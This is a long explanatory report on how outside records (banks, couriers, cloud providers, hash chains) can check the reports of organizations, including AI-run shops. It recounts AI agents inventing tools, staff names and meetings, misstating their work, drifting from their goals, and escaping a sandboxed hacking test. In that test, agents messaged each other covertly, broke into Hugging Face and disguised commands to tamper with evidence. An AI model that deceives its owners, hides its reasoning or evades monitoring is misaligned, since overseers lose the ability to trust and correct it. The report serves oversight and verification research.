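Many custodians earn their fees from the client whose report they might contradict. Credit Suisse's dealings with Archegos show how depending on a client for fees can affect a bank that has its own money at risk. In 2019 Archegos asked Credit Suisse to accept smaller deposits against its swaps and pointed out that another bank already did. Credit Suisse cut the standard deposit to 7.5% of a position, from an average of about 20%. It kept the right to demand more, but did not use it when Archegos's positions grew past the agreed thresholds, apparently "for fear of alienating the client".

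The bank also set each deposit as a fixed dollar amount when the swap began. If a $100 position doubled in value, its $7.50 deposit covered only 3.75% of it. In 2020 the bank chose a manager who had previously covered Archegos in sales and marketing to run the business's risk team.

An ordinary custodian with less at stake has even less reason to ask awkward questions. Suppose it earns 2 million a year from a client and expects to keep the account for five years. It sees something odd and thinks there is a 5% chance of fraud. If asking about it would lose the client, the custodian would lose 10 million in fees. If it would have to pay 100 million for a fraud that came to light, the expected cost of silence is only 5 million, so it says nothing. If it would owe the full 1 billion in the account, as an EU depositary might, the expected cost of silence rises to 50 million, and it is better off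 asking.

A less expensive remedy is to let the owner or regulator choose the custodian and to prevent the manager from dismissing it without their consent. The custodian would still want to keep its fee but would have less reason to please the manager.

If a few custodians hold most companies' assets, an error at one of them affects many reports at once. Prime had agreements with about 140 businesses, and its failure affected thousands of their customers. A large custodian also has power over its clients. It can stop a company from paying wages by freezing its account, and the company may have no alternative even if the custodian is wrong.

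Spreading assets among many custodians reduces both dangers but makes it harder to see the total, as happened with Archegos. The best arrangement is probably several custodians and one register that collects their totals but holds no assets. The register could reveal a missing or duplicated holding, and its failure would not leave anyone unable to pay.

### Does a matching record make a report reliable?

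A reporter whose custodian confirms its figures may argue that a verifier should trust the rest of its report too. The argument needs four premises:

1. The custodian's record is true.
2. The record covers everything relevant.
3. The date of the record is typical.
4. A reporter whose checked figures are true is probably telling the truth elsewhere.

Prime Trust is a good reason to doubt that a custodian's records are always true, but outsiders can check custodians too. A regulator could have added up what Prime owed all its clients and compared the total with its bank statements, which would have made the cash shortage obvious. One client's auditor could not do this, so the reliability of a single confirmation depends on how well the custodian is supervised.

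A record may also be incomplete, because a reporter can have accounts or swaps that it does not mention. A verifier can make the reporter sign a list of all its accounts and debts, then ask other likely banks and lenders whether they know of any more. The reporter can still leave something off the signed list, but if somebody discovers the omission, the reporter will find it harder to excuse as a misunderstanding.

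The balance on the date checked may not be typical, because the reporter may have borrowed to raise it. Frequent checks, like those on US futures brokers, make such borrowing expensive, but they do not reveal a debt that the reporter hides all year.

The fourth premise is the weakest, because a match is strong evidence against some lies and weak evidence against others. Suppose 10% of reporters invent assets, only 2% of those reporters match the custodian's record, and every honest reporter matches it. After a match, the chance that a reporter invented assets falls from 10% to about 0.2%. Suppose instead that 10% hide debts. Hiding a debt does not change the balance, so perhaps 95% of these reporters match, and a match lowers the chance of a hidden debt only to about 9.5%.

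Defenders of custody evidence can answer that a few fixed facts make many other lies more expensive. Cash has to satisfy

opening balance + receipts − payments = closing balance

Suppose the bank confirms an opening balance of 60, receipts of 240, payments of 200 and a closing balance of 100. If the reporter invents sales of 50, it cannot claim to have received the money, because the bank's receipts do not include it. It can say that the customers have not paid yet, but the verifier can ask them. It can also pass off a real receipt as payment for the sales, but then it has to explain away the receipt's real purpose. Each explanation involves another outsider who might contradict it.

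This reply is strong against lies about sales, costs and stock, which usually have to agree with the movement of cash. It is weaker against the missing debts of 70. If the reporter borrowed the money through the confirmed account, the bank statement shows a receipt of 70 and probably the lender's name, and the reporter has to claim the receipt was something other than a loan. If the loan went to an undisclosed account, the confirmed statement doesn't show it. And if the reporter guaranteed another company's loan, the debt may not appear in any account until the lender demands payment.

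## Which facts about an AI-run organization can be held by outsiders

An AI-run organization can write its own ledger, emails and minutes, so a verifier needs to know which facts about it somebody else could hold. An outsider can hold a fact if four things are true:

1. The event crosses the organization's boundary.
2. An outsider records it for its own reasons.
3. The outsider can tell whose event it is.
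4. The organization cannot route round the outsider.

In July 2026 an employee opened Andon Market, the San Francisco shop run by the AI agent Luna, 91 minutes late. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Luna logged this as "no issue". Luna had also arranged for the security company ADT to install an alarm. If ADT records when staff switch the alarm off, that record passes the test, because a person physically enters the shop, ADT logs the time for its own purpose of telling staff from burglars, it knows which shop the alarm is in, and nobody can open the shop without switching the alarm off. With that record, the owner could find out when the shop opened without relying on Luna's log.

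### Eleven kinds of fact

| Fact | Can an outsider hold it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | Yes | The bank has to know what it owes. Banknotes and undisclosed accounts escape. |
| Securities | Yes | A custodian or depository records each holding, though swaps can keep a position out of the organization's name. |
| Property | Partly | A land registry records who owns a building, but no outsider lists the stock inside it. |
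| Payroll and tax | Partly | Employees know what they received. The tax authority often has only what the organization declared. |
| Contracts | Partly | The other party keeps a copy, but the verifier has to know whom to ask. |
| Deliveries | Partly | The courier records a parcel's weight, time and address, not its contents. |
| Customer complaints | Partly | Card companies and regulators record the complaints they receive. A complaint to the organization's own chatbot stays inside. |
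| Model version in use | Partly | A company that runs the model for others knows which version it ran. An organization that runs its own can swap it unseen. |
| Instructions given to agents | Partly | The owners can leave a signed copy of theirs with an outsider. Agents can instruct one another without leaving one. |
| Internal messages | No | An outside chat service may keep copies, but agents can switch to another channel. |
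| Reasons for decisions | No | An outsider can store only what somebody wrote about the reason. |

An outside company can reliably record an organization's payments but not its internal messages, even though both can pass through one. To pay a supplier, an organization needs a channel that the supplier will accept, which usually means a bank. Two agents can exchange messages through any file they can both open, so they can bypass the outside company.

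The owners can improve some of the partial cases by getting outsiders to make records they would not otherwise make. They can print a regulator's address on every receipt, so that unhappy customers know where else to complain. They can pay the courier to open and photograph a few parcels at random, or have every contract above a certain value signed through an outside service that keeps a copy.

### Reasons and intentions

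In August 2026 Andon Labs disclosed that Luna had dismissed a worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Outsiders could confirm some of this. The bank would have a record of the last wage payment, and the worker could say when the job ended.

It is harder to establish who made the decision. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) notes that Luna, the AI manager, had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote. According to News Anyway, the lab prompted Luna to search its memory for policies and to consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended "parting ways", and human staff reviewed the decision and carried it out. The wages would have stopped on the same day if the staff had decided first and asked Luna to write up the reasons, so that date does not show who decided.

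Agents' explanations of their own work can be entirely made up. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes an agent running on GPT-5 that claimed to have a tool for filling an Amazon shopping cart, though no such tool existed. When a founder asked about it, the agent gave the tool's name, inputs and outputs. Another agent, running on gpt-oss-20b, said that a team of four set its prices under regular audits, and it named all four. In that case the lie was visible in the agent's written reasoning, where it noted that it had no real names and could make some up.

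That is a good reason to keep agents' written reasoning and give a copy to an outsider, who can show that nobody edited it later. But this works only while agents write down what they are really doing. Andon Labs tells its agents to summarize their reasoning, and acknowledges that a more capable model could realize that people read the summaries and start using them to hide its motives. The outsider's copy would then prove the date and wording of a false explanation, much as the treasurer's tamper-proof ledger preserved a fictitious receipt.

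### An online retailer's monthly report

Suppose an AI system runs Lumen, an online retailer that sells one kind of lamp for 40. The owners have told the AI to make a profit, and they read its monthly report. For May, the AI reports 5,000 orders and sales of 200,000, but Lumen sold 4,000 lamps for 160,000.

| Outsider | If the report were true | What the outsider finds |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | 200,000 received from customers, before tax | 160,000 |
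| Tax authority | Sales tax declared on 200,000 | Declared on 160,000 |
| Courier | 5,000 parcels | 4,000 |
| Suppliers | 5,000 lamps delivered to Lumen | 4,000 |
| Customers | All of a random sample of 20 confirm their orders | About 16 do |

Lumen can find an innocent explanation for almost any one of these gaps. If it says the missing 40,000 is still with its card processor, the verifier can ask the processor what it owes Lumen. Lumen might also say the 1,000 lamps came from April's stock, but they would still have needed a courier. Declaring tax on 200,000 would remove one mismatch, but it would cost Lumen an extra 8,000 in tax at a rate of 20%.

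Customers are the least reliable source here because Lumen supplies their email addresses, and a language model can reply as 1,000 different people more easily than Wasendorf could reply as one bank. The verifier should pick orders from Lumen's list but get the buyers' contact details from the card processor or the courier, neither of which will have any for invented orders. If one order in five is invented, a random sample of 20 will include at least one invented order about 99% of the time, since 0.8²⁰ is about 0.012.

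In June Lumen reports its sales truthfully. It also reports that it spent 30,000 on advertising because this would earn the owners the most profit over the next year. The bank confirms the payment, the advertising company confirms that it ran the ads, the courier has more parcels on record and the tax return is correct.

Suppose, though, that the agent's goal has drifted. For months it has praised every rise in orders in its notes to itself and then reread them, and it now spends whatever it takes to increase orders. The reason it reports for buying ads is false, even though every outside record is accurate. Further confirmations would not reveal the drift, because an agent that honestly expected the ads to be profitable would have made the same payments. If the owners thought there was a 10% chance of drift before they checked, they should still think so afterwards.

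This can happen without anyone breaking the law, and the trials so far give some reason to worry about it. Andon Labs found that its agents regularly put pleasing customers ahead of profit, which the lab attributes to their training as helpful chatbots. It also found that the agents' language grew more grandiose over time. One chief-executive agent wrote of its "empire", though no agent acted on such language.

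The owners may still notice the results later. If the 30,000 in advertising brought in 2,500 extra orders, each order cost 12. If a lamp earns 9 before advertising, Lumen lost 3 per order, or 7,500 in total. But the agent can reply that these customers will come back next year, and nobody can disprove that for some months. Rules that an outsider can apply without knowing the agent's reasons are more practical. For example, they might cap advertising at 10% of what customers pay and require Lumen to pay its owners at least 15,000 every quarter. An agent with the wrong goal could follow both rules, but it would have less money to spend on that goal.

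### Trials of AI-run businesses

Anthropic and Andon Labs started Project Vend in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. An agent called Claudius, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock for a small shop, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius. Anthropic reported that the shop lost money.

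Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, a separate chief-executive agent called Seymour Cash, and shops in three cities. Meanwhile, Andon Labs installed vending machines at several technology companies, and in April 2026 it opened Andon Market and a café in Stockholm. Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026) gives the café's early figures.

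| Trial | Scale | Result | Who handled the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase, 2025 | One office shop | Lost money | Customers paid through the app Venmo |
| Seven vending machines, to August 2025 | Over $14,000 in sales, over 500 users | No meaningful profit | Andon Labs paid refunds and helped with orders |
| Project Vend, second phase, to December 2025 | San Francisco, New York, London | Few loss-making weeks by the end | A human checked every purchase |
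| Andon Market, from April 2026 | $100,000 | Down $62,000 after four months | Luna had a debit card |
| Stockholm café, from April 2026 | $21,000 | $5,700 in sales and over $16,000 spent by mid-May | The agent set up accounts with wholesalers |

Humans kept control of spending in the office trials, which protected the experiments from the agents' worst ideas. During a "happy hour" promotion, one agent agreed to sell a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit. Its alert to Andon Labs listed the $1,000 as a "major cash injection". A bank's records would have shown whether any cash had arrived, but no bank would have a record of the $48,987 in store credit still owed to the customer after a few other orders.

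The agents' internal records were unreliable, but outsiders could often have corrected them. For a time, Claudius told customers to pay into a Venmo account it had made up, and Venmo's records would have shown that the account did not exist. Its notes described a meeting with Anthropic's security staff, who could have confirmed that it never happened. In one message, Seymour Cash gave a sales target of $15,000, sales to date of $2,649.20 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25. The first two figures imply a gap of $12,350.80, only $63.55 more, but a reader of the message could not tell which of the three was wrong. A payment company's total would have shown whether the sales figure was correct.

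Outside records might also have helped the agents themselves. The café's agent, Mona, bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, along with canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon Labs staff member told the Associated Press that Mona completely forgets an old order once it drops out of the text the model can take in at one time. The wholesalers' invoices would still have listed such orders.

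At Andon Market, customers pick up a telephone and tell Luna, the AI agent, what they are buying, and Luna totals the purchase on a nearby iPad, according to Moneywise. Luna makes the first record of each sale, and an outside company makes another if the customer pays by card. When readers of an internet forum asked for logs showing which decisions humans had made and which the AI had made, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business* replied with Luna's own account of its working week. In it, Luna stated that it made most of its decisions without human input.

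Andon Labs, which owns the shop, has better evidence than that for checking Luna. Its researchers read Luna's messages to employees, according to Entrepreneur, and News Anyway reports that a separate system compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the staff. But when a member of the public wants to check the lab's own account, the lab is the reporter, and it also holds the logs.

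These are small trials, and the companies that ran them also published the results. Anthropic had little reason to exaggerate its own model's failures, which makes that part of its account more believable. Andon Labs is in the business of testing AI systems and may gain from a striking failure. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the Andon Labs founders want to learn how much autonomy an AI can responsibly have and do not plan a chain of shops. The trials are good evidence that agents invent records, but they cannot show how often an agent in an ordinary company would do so, because many of the office customers were trying to trick the agents.

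### Whose agent is it?

AI agents are not legal entities, as Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. An agent therefore cannot open a bank account, sign a lease or employ anyone in its own name. Andon Labs owns Andon Market through a company called Vendings and Stuff, and formally employs the shop's workers. The Stockholm café's website listed a company called Vectorview AB as the operator, according to The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot*.

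Banks have to establish who their customers are, so a bank that holds Lumen's money has on file a named company and a person who answers for it. A verifier can ask banks, landlords and tax offices about that company without knowing anything about its agents. But the company's name does not show which agent ordered a payment, and it does not help a supplier who gets an order from an unknown agent find out who will pay.

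Chan and colleagues propose three tools for such cases. *Identity binding* means checking the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or the agent's actions, as a license plate links a car to its driver. A *certificate* is a statement about the agent, for example about which tools it can use or how closely humans supervise it. An *agent ID* is a unique identifier for one running agent, to which the identity and certificates can be attached. If an agent splits a job among ten helpers it created, the IDs can link all ten back to it.

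An agent's identifier has to come from something other than its behaviour, because the agent can act differently each time it gets the same prompt. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the technology, explains that standards bodies mostly treat agents like other running software. An agent gets a digital document that names it, and newer credentials also tie it to a human or organizational owner, so a counterparty can trace its authority back to that owner.

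An agent can keep its name while the program behind it changes, as Claudius did when Anthropic moved it from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 4.0 and then 4.5. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes using the program itself as the identity. The agent would attach a mathematical proof that a particular program, with a particular configuration, had produced its actions, so anyone who swapped the code could no longer produce a valid proof. The proposal, which has a prototype, also ties the agent to its operator through a biometric check, such as a fingerprint. Such a proof would improve the "model version in use" row of the table, but it would not show whether the program's decisions served the owners.

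Chan and colleagues cite a poor precedent for certificates in TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them at all. Websites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than those without one, probably because a seal was most useful to the sites with the most to hide. A company that certifies agents for a fee would also be tempted to skip the checks.

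### Signed mandates and spending limits

A *payment mandate* is an owner's digitally signed statement of what an agent may buy. Google announced one design, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025. The owner signs the exact basket and price if she is present, or signs limits in advance if the agent will buy things later on its own.

Suppose one of Lumen's owners signs a mandate for packaging, up to 2,000 in June, from any of three named suppliers. The steps are:

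1. She signs with a key that the agent does not have.
2. The agent sends the mandate to a supplier with its order.
3. The supplier checks the signature, the date and the amount, and keeps a copy.
4. The payment company checks the mandate again before it moves the money.

The supplier has its own reason to keep the copy, since it can use it as a defence if the owner later disputes the payment. The mandate gives an outsider a partial record of what the owners told the agent to do, which usually stays inside the organization. It does not show that Lumen needed the packaging, and it is worthless if the owner gets tired of approving baskets and lets the agent use her signing key.

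No supplier can see what the agent has ordered from the other two, so the bank or card company has to enforce the limit on total monthly spending. The bank can also keep the agent's money in a separate account, so the agent can spend no more than the owners have put in.

Spending limits apply only to money leaving the account, so they don't restrict what the agent promises. The $50,000 of store credit would not have triggered any limit. In another case, an Anthropic engineer offered Claudius a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour Cash drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65, under which the shop would pay the difference if the price rose, and was ready to go ahead. At a January price of $0.80, the shop would have owed $60. No money would have moved until then, so the bank would have had nothing to block. A member of staff stopped the deal by pointing out that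 a 1958 US law bans such contracts for onions.

### Cost, delay and privacy

A bank, a card processor and a courier can send a verifier their totals automatically. Suppliers and customers usually need a letter or a call. At 15 minutes each, contacting 10 suppliers and 20 customers every month takes seven and a half hours. That is reasonable for a retailer with sales of 200,000 a month, but hardly for a café that sold $5,700 worth of food and drink in its first few weeks. The café's owner would do better to check the bank balance daily and call one supplier a month.

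Delay matters more with agents than with human managers because agents can commit a company so quickly. Andon Market lost about $15,500 a month. At that rate, its $100,000 would have run out in under seven months, before an annual audit. Daily bank records are fast enough to catch losses of that kind, but too slow for an event like the happy hour in which an agent offered everything for $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. By its own estimate, the agent had promised goods costing $493,345 against revenue of $40. Andon Labs avoided paying because the agent asked for guidance and then cancelled the orders. Requiring human approval before any large order would have provided a check that didn't depend on the agent asking.

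Lumen's courier can protect customers' privacy by reporting a count of 4,000 parcels without the addresses, just as a bank can report a balance without the payments. Chan and colleagues warn that agent IDs could reduce anonymity, which could endanger people and discourage whistleblowers, and that attackers could use the IDs to pick out valuable targets. They suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the link between an agent and its owner and reveal it only when somebody needs redress. This protects privacy better than a public list, but the intermediary's records would be a target for theft.

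None of this protects employees from the agent itself. Luna posted one worker's salary in a public Slack channel.

### Activity that moves out of sight

An organization whose recorded activity gets more scrutiny may shift to activity that nobody records. The economists Paul Carrillo, Dina Pomeranz and Monica Singhal studied firms in Ecuador that had declared less revenue than other parties' records implied. When the tax authority wrote to the firms about the difference, many raised their declared revenue. They also raised their declared costs, which outsiders recorded less well, by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue. As a result, the authority collected very little additional tax, even though it had more accurate figures for the firms' revenue.

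Something similar happened in Project Vend, with no sign that it was planned. Anthropic introduced a chief executive, Seymour Cash, partly to stop Claudius from giving so much away. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up an item's full price rather than part of it. Seymour Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers but granted about eight times as many. Anthropic changed several other things in the same period, so Seymour Cash may not have caused all of this. Still, an owner who watched only the discounts would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

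An agent can invent new ways of giving money away faster than the owners can list them, so the owners need to measure something they all affect. Discounts, refunds and free items all leave Lumen with less cash for each lamp the courier carries, so the owners can divide the bank's figure for net receipts by the courier's count of parcels. In May that is 160,000 ÷ 4,000 = 40. If the ratio falls to 31 in July while the price is still 40, the agent is giving money away somehow. The ratio would not reveal store credits until customers spent them.

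The owners can try to discourage other parties from accepting unrecorded promises, as British law discourages lenders from leaving a claim on a company's assets unregistered. Lumen's owners could state on every invoice and order page that a contract or store credit above $500 binds the company only if it appears on a list kept by an outside firm. A customer offered $50,000 of credit would have good reason to check the list. Courts might not always enforce the notice, particularly against a consumer who never saw it, and small promises would still go unrecorded. An agent could also split one large credit into 100 credits of $500 each, unless the outside firm requires every credit to be listed once a customer's total passes the limit.

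## Cloud and compute providers as outside record-keepers

An AI-run organization will usually run its agents on computers rented from a *cloud provider*, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, or pay another company to run a model for it. The company renting out the machines has to record their use to bill for it, and the customer cannot edit that record.

### Three kinds of record in one data centre

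The provider itself records who pays for the account, how many AI chips the customer rented and for how many hours, and how much data went in and out. It also logs *management commands*, such as starting a machine, deleting a disk or giving a new user access. Amazon's CloudTrail service, for example, shows the past 90 days of these commands in a list that customers can read but not change.

The customer writes other records on the rented machines, including its ledger, emails and agents' logs. These are on the provider's disks, but the customer can alter them, so they are no more reliable than files in its own office.

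Encryption can hide the customer's records from the provider. Many customers encrypt stored files with a key that only they have. With *confidential computing*, the chip also keeps data encrypted in memory while a program works on it, so the provider's engineers cannot read it.

| Record | Example | What the provider can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the provider | 8 chips rented throughout May, or 5,952 chip-hours | That the account used them |
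| Written by the customer on a rented machine | An agent's log of its own tests | At most, that the file exists |
| Encrypted by the customer | Messages between agents | That data of a certain size exist |

Only the provider's own records are independent evidence. When an agent at HurumoAI invented a performance improvement, a cloud provider's log might have shown that nobody had started a test machine that month. That would have been a good reason to question the claim, but it would not have disproved it, because someone could have run the tests on a laptop. The log also records only which login was used, so if an agent uses its owner's password, its commands will appear under the owner's name.

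Confidential computing lets a chip give outsiders a signed *attestation*, a statement containing the digital fingerprint of the program it has loaded. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how such hardware could check a workload without exposing the customer's code or data. The chip maker vouches for the signing key, so a verifier has to trust the maker as well as the cloud provider.

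### A proposal to make providers keep records for regulators

The best-known proposal for using these records comes from Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*. Governments rely heavily on what AI companies report about themselves, and the companies have growing incentives to obscure the results. Heim and colleagues want compute providers to act as intermediaries, as banks do in the fight against money laundering. They describe four roles:

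- *securers* protect AI models and data from theft
- *record keepers* retain basic information about customers and their use of the machines
- *verifiers* check customers' identities and what kind of work they are doing
- *enforcers* limit or cut off customers who break the rules

Providers already collect much of the necessary data for billing and managing their machines. Heim and colleagues think this data is probably enough to show how much computing a job used and whether it was *training*, which creates or changes a model, or *inference*, which uses a finished one. Without access to a customer's code and data, a provider could not tell what data the customer trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test.

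The amount of computing is a simple product:

C = n × t × s × u

where n is the number of chips, t the time in seconds, s the operations a chip can do per second and u the share of that speed it achieves. A US executive order in force from October 2023 until January 2025 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. If a chip can do 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieves 40% of that, such a run takes about 69 million chip-hours, or 50,000 chips for 58 days. The provider knows n, t and s but has to estimate u. If the true figure is 30%, the same chip-hours amount to only 0.75 × 10²⁶ operations, and the developer has nothing to report.

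A developer could also divide the run among five providers, and each would see about 14 million chip-hours. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends assuming that apparently separate customers of a cloud provider may all be working for one actor. Somebody would have to add up the totals across providers, which nobody did across Archegos's banks.

The proposal covers only the few companies that develop or deploy the most advanced models, so it would not apply to a small retailer run by agents. The retailer's owners could still get the same records by giving their auditor read-only access to the cloud account.

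### How well usage data identify training

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether readings that Nvidia chips already produce can show that a customer is training a model. It used nine readings, taken once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. None reveals the customer's code or data. Training leaves a physical trace partly because the step that corrects a model takes about twice as much computation as the step that produces an answer.

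Over 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, their program distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It caught 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work. They then disguised training using 20 families of techniques and tested the program on each family without first showing it examples from that family. Average accuracy was still 92.2%, but accuracy in the hardest cases ranged from 43%, which is worse than random guessing, to 87%.

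Even at the accuracy of the main result, the program would raise many false alarms at a busy provider. If 100 of 10,000 jobs are undeclared training, it should catch about 99 of them. It would also flag about 303 of the other 9,900, so about three in four alarms would be false. The provider would then have to ask customers for explanations, much as MF Global's banks had to ask the firm about its transfers.

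An outside meter does not rely on readings from the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current drawn by a single Nvidia H200 chip ten million times a second. From five-second recordings, they separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models their program had not seen. The recordings covered 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work.

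*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses this kind of measurement to check what customers declare. One of its detectors is trained only on examples of the declared work, so it can flag anything that looks different without needing examples of cheating. This is close to reconciling two records, the customer's declaration and the measured current.

The largest test in Rahman and Tajdari's work used eight chips at once, while a leading developer uses tens of thousands. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) studies the power draw of a whole data centre, but it uses simulated data because no real measurements were available. The results so far are therefore good evidence about small groups of chips but weak evidence about large data centres.

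For an AI-run company, the most useful application may be checking for forbidden retraining. If the owners have barred their agents from retraining the model that runs the business, a sign of training on the company's rented chips would be a reason to investigate. It would not show whether the agents had written themselves new instructions, because that requires no training.

### Chaining log entries together

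An organization can make its own log harder to alter by giving an outsider a fingerprint of it. In a *hash chain*, the fingerprint, or hash, of each entry also depends on the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is the new entry, h(i−1) is the previous hash, and H is the function that calculates the new hash. The organization sends the latest hash to an outsider, such as its cloud provider or auditor, who records when it arrived.

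As a toy example, let H multiply the previous hash by 5, add the new entry and keep the remainder after dividing by 97. The starting hash is 0, and an agent logs payments of 12, 30 and 8:

- h(1) = 5 × 0 + 12 = 12
- h(2) = 5 × 12 + 30 = 90
- h(3) = 5 × 90 + 8 = 458, which leaves 70

The outsider stores the final value, 70. If the agent later changes the second payment to 20, h(2) becomes 80 and h(3) becomes 20, the remainder of 408. Anyone who recalculates the chain and compares the result with the stored 70 will see that somebody has changed the log. The agent could restore the 70 in this toy function by also changing the last payment to 58, but there is no known practical way to do this with a real hash function.

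But if the agent also made a payment of 50 and never logged it, the log still contains 12, 30 and 8, and the final hash is still 70. Only an outside record, such as the bank's, would reveal the fourth payment.

The organization can rewrite any entries it has made since it last sent a hash to the outsider, so sending one every hour gives much better protection than sending one every month. Amazon's CloudTrail can produce an hourly file that contains the hashes of its latest logs and is linked to the previous hour's file by a digital signature. The outsider should also keep a copy of the log itself, because if the organization deletes the only copy, the hash will show that a log existed but not what it contained.

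### What US brokers have to keep

US law already requires brokers to keep records that they cannot secretly change. Under SEC rule 17a-4, they must keep many records, including business messages, for at least three years, and some for six. From 1997, brokers that stored these records electronically had to use a format that nobody could rewrite or erase. Since 2023, they have been able to use a system with a complete audit trail instead. The trail must show every change and deletion, when it happened and who made it, so that an examiner can recreate the original record.

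The rule also used to require a broker to have an outside party with access to its electronic records, which promised the SEC in writing to hand them over if the broker did not. The SEC's 2022 amendments let a broker appoint one of its own senior officers instead. This is cheaper but less independent, because the officer works for the broker.

The SEC also made an allowance for cloud providers, which may be unable to read the records they store. If the broker has its own access to the records, the provider can promise to help the SEC obtain them and not to obstruct it. A similar promise from an AI-run company's provider would let a verifier get the files even if the company refused to cooperate, but the verifier would still need the key to any encrypted files.

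Like the hash chain, the unalterable storage required by Rule 17a-4 protects only the records that reach it. In December 2021 JPMorgan's brokerage arm agreed to pay the SEC $125 million because it had not kept business messages that employees sent by text and WhatsApp on their personal phones. The SEC has since brought similar cases against dozens of firms.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 AI agents also used an unofficial channel, during the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents found a way to exchange messages and reach the outside world, and hundreds of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report on the incident and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) give these dates:

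| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in an earlier run of the same test. Staff on call advise that stopping the run is not required. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack. It does not know which model is behind it. |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack has affected OpenAI's data. |
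| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises another alert. Staff see no connection with Hugging Face. |
| 20 July | The two companies compare their findings and OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly. |

Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Hugging Face had its own log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, which it kept to protect its systems from any attacker.

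On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face login credentials among files its agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. Its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. Two separately kept sets of records agreed on several details, which was strong evidence that they described the same event.

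OpenAI (2026) announced publicly that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. This is true of the 19 July alert, but the alert did not show whom OpenAI's agents had attacked. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked to have the credentials cancelled.

OpenAI also had earlier internal records that could have led it to act sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand why this mattered. Like the NFA with Peregrine's true bank balance, OpenAI had the evidence in its files, but nobody drew the right conclusion from it.

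Misbehaviour that stays inside a company has no outside victim to report it. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its testing. According to Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had made only 27 public. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety and says all major developers face such risks.

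### What the outside investigators received

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to study the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They received more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

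The researchers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. They also could not question the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI had deactivated. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the messages in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The review also did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or of its own investigation. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, though METR states that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

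METR tested whether the transcripts were complete by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that its transcripts covered agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. However, both sets of records came from OpenAI, so the test could not rule out gaps common to both.

The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. In over 7% of the transcripts, an agent had disguised one command as another. The cases the researchers found were small trials and easy to spot. By 19 July agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the message board, and OpenAI did not copy the board's contents until the next day. METR thought it unlikely that agents had materially changed the messages but could not rule it out. If the system had sent a hash of the board to an outsider every hour, the researchers could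 have checked for later changes.

Because there was so much text, the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR acknowledged that it could not be confident of detecting lies in the model's analysis. A model from another company would have been better for at least part of the work, although it too would have needed human checks.

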